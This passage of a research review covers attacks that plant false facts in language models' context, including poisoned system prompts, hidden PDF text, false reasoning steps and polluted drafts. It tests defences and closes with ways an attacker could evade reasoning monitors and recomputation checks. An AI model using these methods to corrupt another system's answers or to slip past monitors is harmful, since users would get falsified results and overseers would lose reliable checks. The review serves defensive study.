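In *System Prompt Poisoning*, Guo and Cai (2025) tested several ways to poison a system prompt. Some were plain instructions, such as an order to lower every score, rather than planted errors. Others used worked examples. One set compared decimals by treating the digits after the point as a whole number. This method correctly ranks 9.8 above 9.7, because 8 is greater than 7, but it also ranks 7.18 above 7.8, because 18 is greater than 8. Someone who checked only the answers in the examples would find nothing wrong.

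Guo and Cai report that these false methods worked well on ordinary models and moderately well on large reasoning models, which sometimes detected the faulty logic and hesitated. In the decimal task, asking DeepSeek-V3 to think step by step did not prevent the error, but giving it detailed correct steps did. They grade each attack as highly effective, partly effective or not effective, without percentages. They also class GPT-4o as a reasoning model, which it is not in the usual sense, so only their results for DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller version apply to reasoning models.

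The models had everything they needed to compare two decimals correctly. The attack requires unusual access. Guo and Cai suggest that an attacker could break into the application, compromise software it depends on, intercept its traffic, or distribute an application that already contains the false prompt. An attacker with this access could often gain more from other attacks than from causing arithmetic errors.

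### Case reports

A PDF can contain text that software extracts but a reader never sees. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, tested this with two versions of an Algebra II quiz. Both showed the same five questions and optional challenge on the page, but one also contained a hidden sixth problem, to solve *t*² − 11*t* + 24 = 0, and several hidden requests to AI systems. Howard gave each version to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and asked for a complete answer sheet.

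Both assistants solved the sixth problem when the file included it, correctly giving 3 and 8. They did not visibly comply with the hidden requests, such as one to identify the model. Both told the user that the extra problem was in the file's text but not on the printed page. Each assistant was run only once on each version, so the test can't establish a failure rate.

The quiz shows that hidden text can reach a model and change the work it does. It does not show that hidden text can corrupt an answer, because the hidden problem was a task, not a false statement. Someone could hide the false equation "14 × 36 = 494" in a stock report the same way, but a model might recompute the product or tell the user about the hidden line.

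False statements can also affect judgements that involve no calculation. According to Techzine, Cloudflare's researchers found that short, false assurances in files could sway models' verdicts on whether code was safe.

None of these studies or accounts documents a real attack in which someone planted a false intermediate fact to corrupt a calculation. That is only weak evidence that nobody has tried it, because a successful attack would look like an ordinary model mistake. Tao and Yin could compare the true and false tool outputs because their software recorded both, but a storekeeper who gets 407 would see only the false one.

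Attackers may also have little reason to use this method. An injected instruction can make an agent send money or reveal a password, while a false intermediate result changes one number. If an attacker falsifies the stock record instead, investigators would probably classify that as ordinary fraud, even if a model later read the figure.

The prompt-injection success rates in system cards, the reports developers publish on tests of their models, cover planted errors only if the test counts a corrupted answer as a success for the attacker. If the test counts only hijacked actions, such as sending an email the user never requested, a model that reads 494 and reports 407 passes. A model's resistance to planted errors can differ widely from its resistance to hijacked actions, as it did for the reasoning model that Song and colleagues tested.

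## Tests of defences

A useful defence raises accuracy on inputs that contain a planted error without lowering it on sound inputs. The second requirement matters because most inputs are sound. Developers can add a defence to the prompt, the text the model reads, the model's training, or software outside the model.

### Telling the model to look for errors

The easiest defence to apply is an instruction. Feng and colleagues told models to correct any false information in the user's message and showed them how. The scores below cover questions that each model had already answered correctly once.

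| Model | False equations, no instruction | False equations, with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.74% | 26.80% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.41% | 38.67% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 38.30% | 44.11% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 56.69% | 69.06% |
| Qwen-2-72B | 73.46% | 74.93% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 26.38% | 21.39% |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 55.84% | 54.98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.64% | 88.21% |

With the instruction, five models improved and three got worse. Llama-3.2-1B got worse because nearly all of its corrections were wrong, such as replacing 494 with 514. It attempted a correction in 51.50% of responses, up from 2.25% without the instruction. Across the eight models, the share of responses with a right correction rose from 9.75% to 48.25%.

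The instruction also has a cost on clean questions. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on them fell from 98.03% to 96.13%. If a defence gains *g* percentage points on poisoned questions and loses *l* on clean ones, it reduces the total number of mistakes only when the poisoned share of questions is above

*l* / (*l* + *g*).

For GPT-4o-mini this is 1.90 / (1.90 + 2.57), or about 43%. Few systems receive that high a share of poisoned questions. The instruction could still be worthwhile if a mistake chosen by an attacker does much more harm than an ordinary one. Both differences are also small enough to be uncertain.

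Asking a model to review its own work does little against SEED, the attack in which a platform supplies false opening steps. Peng and colleagues found that self-review reduced the attack's success by no more than 10%. The reviewing model reads the same false steps again, and they are consistent with the answer.

A developer who controls the model's reasoning can also insert a word of doubt. Von Recum and colleagues tested this by adding "Wait" on logic problems. Recovery from a false fact was already nearly complete and rose by only 0.44 to 1.05 percentage points. Recovery from an unrelated opening rose by 20.51 points when the opening came early in the reasoning and by 6.68 points when it came late. "Wait" may therefore do more to help a model detect a change of subject than a false statement. The researchers knew where the error was, but an operator would not.

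### Cleaning the context

One defence is to have the model clean up a suspect text before using it. Cheng and colleagues tested two ways of doing this with wrong drafts. In the simpler one, the model rewrites the draft to improve it, then solves the problem with the new version in its context. In the other, the model writes a general strategy for the problem without using the draft, then uses that strategy to filter the draft, keeping only the steps that seem correct and useful.

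The table gives results for 132 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. No column includes an order to check the draft.

| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Rewritten draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.24% | 38.16% | 46.88% | 54.88% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 46.97% | 26.66% | 33.33% | 43.70% |
| Nemotron-32B | 66.81% | 39.44% | 48.15% | 68.47% |
| Nemotron-7B | 51.61% | 27.46% | 35.27% | 55.73% |
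| Qwen3-32B | 57.62% | 22.68% | 27.04% | 58.38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.77% | 18.75% | 25.24% | 45.27% |

Filtering recovered most of the loss here, and rewriting recovered much less. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the wrong draft still influences the model while it rewrites. Filtering did less well on code reasoning, where it raised Qwen3-32B's score from 53.96% to 62.90%, compared with 75.83% without a draft.

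Their figures also support a simpler defence, deleting the draft. Across three tasks and six models, filtering always beat leaving the wrong draft in place, but it beat having no draft in only 5 of the 18 combinations. Filtering also at least doubles the cost of running the model. It makes more sense when the suspect text contains information the model needs, such as the number of boxes in the storeroom. These drafts contained no such information, so the experiment doesn't show whether a filter would keep the true figures and remove the false ones.

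### Training on early corrections

Correcting an error helps more when the model does it early. Feng and colleagues edited the responses of three small Llama models so that the first step correctly fixed the error. Accuracy rose from about 38% to 77% for the 11-billion-parameter model, from 38% to 71% for the 3-billion one, and from 41% to only 47% for the smallest. Later corrections helped less. For the smallest model, a correct fix after the first tenth of the steps could leave accuracy lower than no correction.

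They then used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses, to teach GPT-4o-mini to correct errors early. They paired 1,054 questions containing false equations, separate from the test questions, with responses that corrected the error in the first step.

| GPT-4o-mini | Without false equations | With false equations |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.03% | 85.64% |
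| With the instruction to correct errors | 96.13% | 88.21% |
| Fine-tuned | 95.31% | 95.11% |
| Fine-tuned, with the instruction | 95.71% | 95.68% |

This is a large improvement, but fine-tuning also lowered the model's accuracy on clean questions. The 95.68% is 2.4% below the original model's 98.03%. Feng and colleagues describe the gap as only 0.03% because they compare the result with the fine-tuned model's accuracy without false equations. By the formula above, fine-tuning with the instruction reduces total mistakes if more than about 19% of questions are poisoned, a much lower threshold than for the instruction alone.

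Every training example contained something to correct, which may explain the loss on clean questions. The fine-tuned model attempted a correction in all its responses to false equations, and about 80% of those corrections were right when it was given the instruction. A good further test would be to give it true equations and count how often it "corrects" them.

### Training a model to start again

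Cheng and colleagues tried to teach GPT-OSS-20B to abandon a wrong draft. They gathered 40,000 problems with wrong drafts and 40,000 with correct ones. For each wrong draft, they took a passage in which the model had checked the draft and judged it incorrect, then joined it to a solution the model had written without seeing any draft. For each correct draft, they joined a passage in which the model judged the draft correct to a short template that reused the draft's answer. They then fine-tuned the model on these combined texts.

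| Problem set | No draft, before training | Wrong draft, before training | Wrong draft, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% | 40.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |
| HMMT 2024 | 40.2% | 13.3% | 19.2% |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 21.2% | 27.8% |

Training recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy on AIME 2024 but much less on the other three sets, though all four sets are very small. Accuracy also dropped noticeably when the draft was correct, even though half of the training examples had taught the model to reuse correct drafts.

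For this model, removing the instruction to check the draft worked better than training. Without that instruction, the untrained model scored higher than the trained model on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. On HMMT 2025, it scored 42.26%, compared with 27.8% for the trained model. The training may have partly repaired a weakness that the instruction had created.

### Reinforcement learning on flawed openings

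Reinforcement learning trains a model to recover from planted errors without the example recoveries used in supervised fine-tuning. Amjith, Dusad and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-4B with 500 competition problems in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (December 2025).

For each flawed example, GPT-4o-mini wrote one opening step with a single subtle mistake. The training software placed that step at the start of Qwen's reply, and Qwen finished the solution twice. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. GRPO then made the better attempt more likely, so the model learned nothing when both attempts succeeded or both failed. If each attempt had a 20% chance of recovering from the mistake, this would happen in 68% of pairs.

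Some versions of the model were trained on calculation errors such as a flipped sign, some on reasoning errors such as a misapplied rule, and one on both. Each score below is out of 100 problems.

| Training | Clean problems | Flawed openings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 20 |
| Clean problems only | 41 | 19 |
| Calculation errors | 37 | 21 |
| Reasoning errors | 38 | 23 |
| Both kinds of error | 41 | 24 |

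The order of the results is plausible, but the differences are too small to rely on. Each score has a standard error of four to five problems, so the lead of 24 over 19 could easily be due to chance, and Amjith and colleagues acknowledge that the error bars overlap. Even the ten-problem gain on clean problems is only about one and a half standard errors. If the ranking is real, ordinary training improves a model's mathematics but not its recovery from errors, which fits the theory that models have had little training in rejecting false information in their context. The best version still solved far fewer problems after a flawed opening than on the clean set.

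### Guided adversarial self-play

Guided adversarial self-play, or GASP, reports by far the largest gains. Li and colleagues published it in 2026 and tested it on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. One model plays both attacker and solver:

1. The model solves a problem that it can reliably solve. Software keeps the first 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the working and sets aside roughly the next tenth.
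2. The same model, with a different prompt, acts as a "polluter". It edits that tenth so that at least one mathematical statement is false, without changing the style. It might turn "14 × 36 = 504" into "14 × 36 = 494".
3. With its ordinary prompt, the model continues from the false passage. An attempt earns 1 if it reaches the right answer and 0 if it does not.
4. The polluter earns 1 when the solver fails. Training alternates between five updates to the solver and five to the polluter, so the errors should get harder as the solver improves.

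Recoveries are so rare at the start that GRPO often has no success to reinforce, even with 64 attempts in a group. GASP therefore adds guidance. The software shows the model both the true passage and the false one, and asks for a short repair that could follow the false one. It then trains the model to write that repair when it sees only the false passage. The full objective for the solver is

*J* = *J*_GRPO + *λJ*_guide.

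*J*_GRPO rewards correct answers, *J*_guide rewards making the repair more probable, and *λ* sets the weight of the guidance. The weight was 0.07 for most of the models and fell to zero towards the end of training.

Li and colleagues also tried repairs written by GPT-5, which worked less well. They argue that this is because the benefit of one training step is roughly proportional to π(*w* | *s*), the probability that the model already gives to the repair *w* after the false text *s*. A small model would almost never produce GPT-5's wording, so training on that wording achieves little. The derivation assumes that the repairs are otherwise comparable.

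The table shows accuracy on GSM8K school maths problems. GPT-5 wrote the false passages, and the columns for those passages cover only problems that the tested model had solved in all four attempts without them.

| Model | Clean, before | Clean, after GASP | False passage, before | Self-play without guidance | With GPT-5's repairs | Full GASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 58.7% | 70.3% | 12.4% | 34.4% | 52.7% | 95.6% |
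| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 67.9% | 72.4% | 14.3% | 36.7% | 56.0% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.2% | 82.9% | 13.8% | 40.5% | 61.4% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 93.7% | 14.7% | 44.4% | 66.9% | 98.7% |

Across all of GSM8K, including problems the models could not reliably solve, accuracy after a false passage rose from 7–10% to 78.5–85.7%. Accuracy on clean problems also rose, so there is no visible trade-off. However, Li and colleagues did not compare their method with ordinary reinforcement learning on clean problems, which alone might have produced much of that gain.

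When the polluter didn't learn during training, accuracy on the whole benchmark reached only 23% to 40%. When GPT-5 replaced it, accuracy reached 74% to 83%, although GPT-5 wasn't learning either. Training the solver seems to require difficult errors, whether or not they come from a polluter that adapts.

The models' scores before GASP training are hard to reconcile with other evidence. Von Recum and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B recovered from an early false fact 82.9% of the time on competition problems, but in Li and colleagues' test it recovered 12.4% of the time on school problems. GPT-5's edits may be harder to spot than an invented fact. But Li and colleagues also limited replies to 1,024 tokens during training. If a similar limit applied in the test, the untrained models may have run out of tokens while recovering, and GASP may have raised their scores partly by teaching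 them to be brief.

GASP also helped much less with complete wrong solutions. When models had to revise their own failed attempts, they fixed 6.1% to 10.7% of them, up from 0.2% to 4.2%. These problems were already harder for the models, so the comparison is rough. Still, the ability to catch one false line may not make a model much better at correcting an entire wrong solution.

### Checks outside the model

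Ordinary software can check arithmetic independently of the surrounding text. It can find each equation in the clerk's note or the model's working, compute one side and compare it with the other. It would reject "14 × 36 = 494" every time with very little computation, provided the attacker does not control the software.

Recomputation can confirm that a calculation is correct, but not that the problem calls for it. It would pass "14 + 36 = 50", which is correct arithmetic but the wrong step. It would also pass "14 × 34 = 476", whether the 34 came from a falsified record or from SEED's changed problem.

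Software can catch some of these cases by running the model both with and without the untrusted text, here the clerk's note, and raising an alarm if the answers differ. If one answer were 407 and the other 417, the storekeeper would know to look at the note. Cheng and colleagues' no-draft scores show how much accuracy the second run can preserve. The check doubles the computation and raises false alarms. A model that makes ordinary mistakes 5% of the time would disagree with itself on up to about 10% of clean questions. The check also fails when the problem needs a figure that appears only in the untrusted text.

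A third approach is to record where each figure came from. In the storeroom example, 14, 36 and 87 come from the question, and 494 comes from the note. The software could reject any product that comes from a note when it can calculate the product itself. It could also catch SEED's "10 × 34 = 340", because 34 appears nowhere in the question. With a falsified stock record, it cannot detect that 34 is wrong, but it can show the storekeeper that the whole answer depends on one document. Reliable records are difficult to get, because a model may use a figure without naming its source, as GPT-4o often did with hints, and software that matches numbers fails when the same number appears in two places.

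These three checks follow from how arithmetic and records work, but there is little direct evidence on how well they perform against planted errors. There is more evidence on monitors that read a model's reasoning. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, built one from an ordinary language model and a long prompt. After each step the main model takes, the monitor receives the problem, any background text and all the steps so far. It decides whether the new step contains one of nine kinds of error, such as a calculation error, an inconsistency or a missed condition. If the monitor finds an error, the software stops the main model.

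In a test on 450 flawed solutions, the monitor identified the first bad step 87.11% of the time when it used Gemini 3 Flash and 83.56% when it used the small open model gpt-oss-20b. A specialised model that scores steps in mathematical solutions identified it 68.00% of the time, and a prompt for finding factual mistakes did so 36.22% of the time.

Gemini found 92% of calculation errors both with and without the list of nine error types, so a developer worried mainly about a false product could use a much simpler prompt. For repetitive loops, the list raised the rate from 2% to 94%. Missed conditions were the hardest to find, at 42%.

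Wang and colleagues report negligible delay and a false-alarm rate near zero on correct reasoning. The flawed solutions they tested included some from BadChain and from attacks that plant a false answer, but none from SEED, whose steps imitate normal working. Stopping the model doesn't produce the right answer. It would defeat the thief, who needs the system to report 407, but it might satisfy the rival, who only wants the system to fail. The monitor must also be able to read the reasoning, so where a provider encrypts it, only the provider can run a monitor.

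### When voting makes the error more certain

A common way to improve accuracy is to run a model several times and take the most frequent answer. This works when the wrong answers differ from run to run, but a planted error leads the runs to the same wrong answer.

Suppose that each run that reads the clerk's note answers 407 with probability 0.55, answers 417 with probability 0.40, and gives some other answer the rest of the time. If an answer has probability *p* in each of *n* independent runs, with *n* odd, the chance that it gets more than half of the votes is

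∑ C(*n*, *k*) *pᵏ*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2.

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The last column of the table is for runs that were not given the note and answer 417 with probability 0.95.

| Votes | Majority for 407, note present | Majority for 417, note present | Majority for 417, note absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 40% | 95% |
| 11 | 63% | 25% | Over 99.99% |
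| 101 | 84% | 2% | Over 99.99% |

Voting works as it should without the note, but with the note present, a hundred extra votes make the right answer far less likely to win. An operator who sees a clear majority for 407, the wrong answer, also has less reason to check it.

Voting can also work when only some of the runs read the note. If a share *m* of the runs reads it, the expected share of votes for 407 is 0.55*m*, and for 417 it is 0.40*m* + 0.95(1 − *m*). On these numbers, 407 leads only when *m* is above about 86%, so a developer doesn't have to keep the note away from every run, as long as a fair number of them work without it. This defence requires the question to contain everything the model needs. If all the runs take the falsified figure of 34 from the same record, they will all answer 389.

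### Which defence suits which error

The table rates the defences against three errors from the storeroom: the false product, the false statement that a gross is 136, and the falsified count of 34 bolts per box. Most of the ratings are inferred from how each defence works, because the tests mainly used errors like the false product.

| Defence | 14 × 36 = 494 | A gross is 136 | 34 bolts a box | Tested against an attacker who knew of it? |
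|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to correct errors | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | No |
| Filtering the text | Often | If the model knows the fact | No | No |
| Fine-tuning on early corrections | Usually | If the model knows the fact | No | No |
| GASP | Usually | If the model knows the fact | No | During training only |
| Recomputation in code | Yes | No | No | No |
| Solving without the text | Usually | If the model knows the fact | Only if a trusted source also gives the figure | No |
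| Recording sources | Yes, if the records are reliable | Shows where it came from | Shows where it came from | No |
| Reasoning monitor | Usually | If the monitor knows the fact | No | Yes, according to Wang and colleagues |

During training, GASP's solver faced an opponent that learned from the solver's weaknesses, which most defences have not faced. But nobody searched for errors that would beat the finished model. GPT-5 wrote the test errors without adapting them to that model.

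Wang and colleagues report that their monitor resisted attackers who tried to evade it. They assume that the attacker has no direct access to the monitor. That assumption may be weak, because an attacker may have written some of the problem or background text that the monitor reads. They also prompt the monitor not to flag tentative statements, so that it won't interrupt a model exploring ideas. An attacker who can write part of the reasoning could try to avoid being flagged by phrasing the false product as a guess.

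An attacker who knows how other defences work can get around them in equally obvious ways. If a system deletes drafts, the attacker can put the error in a document that the system needs. If it recomputes every product, the attacker can leave the products alone and change 36 to 34.
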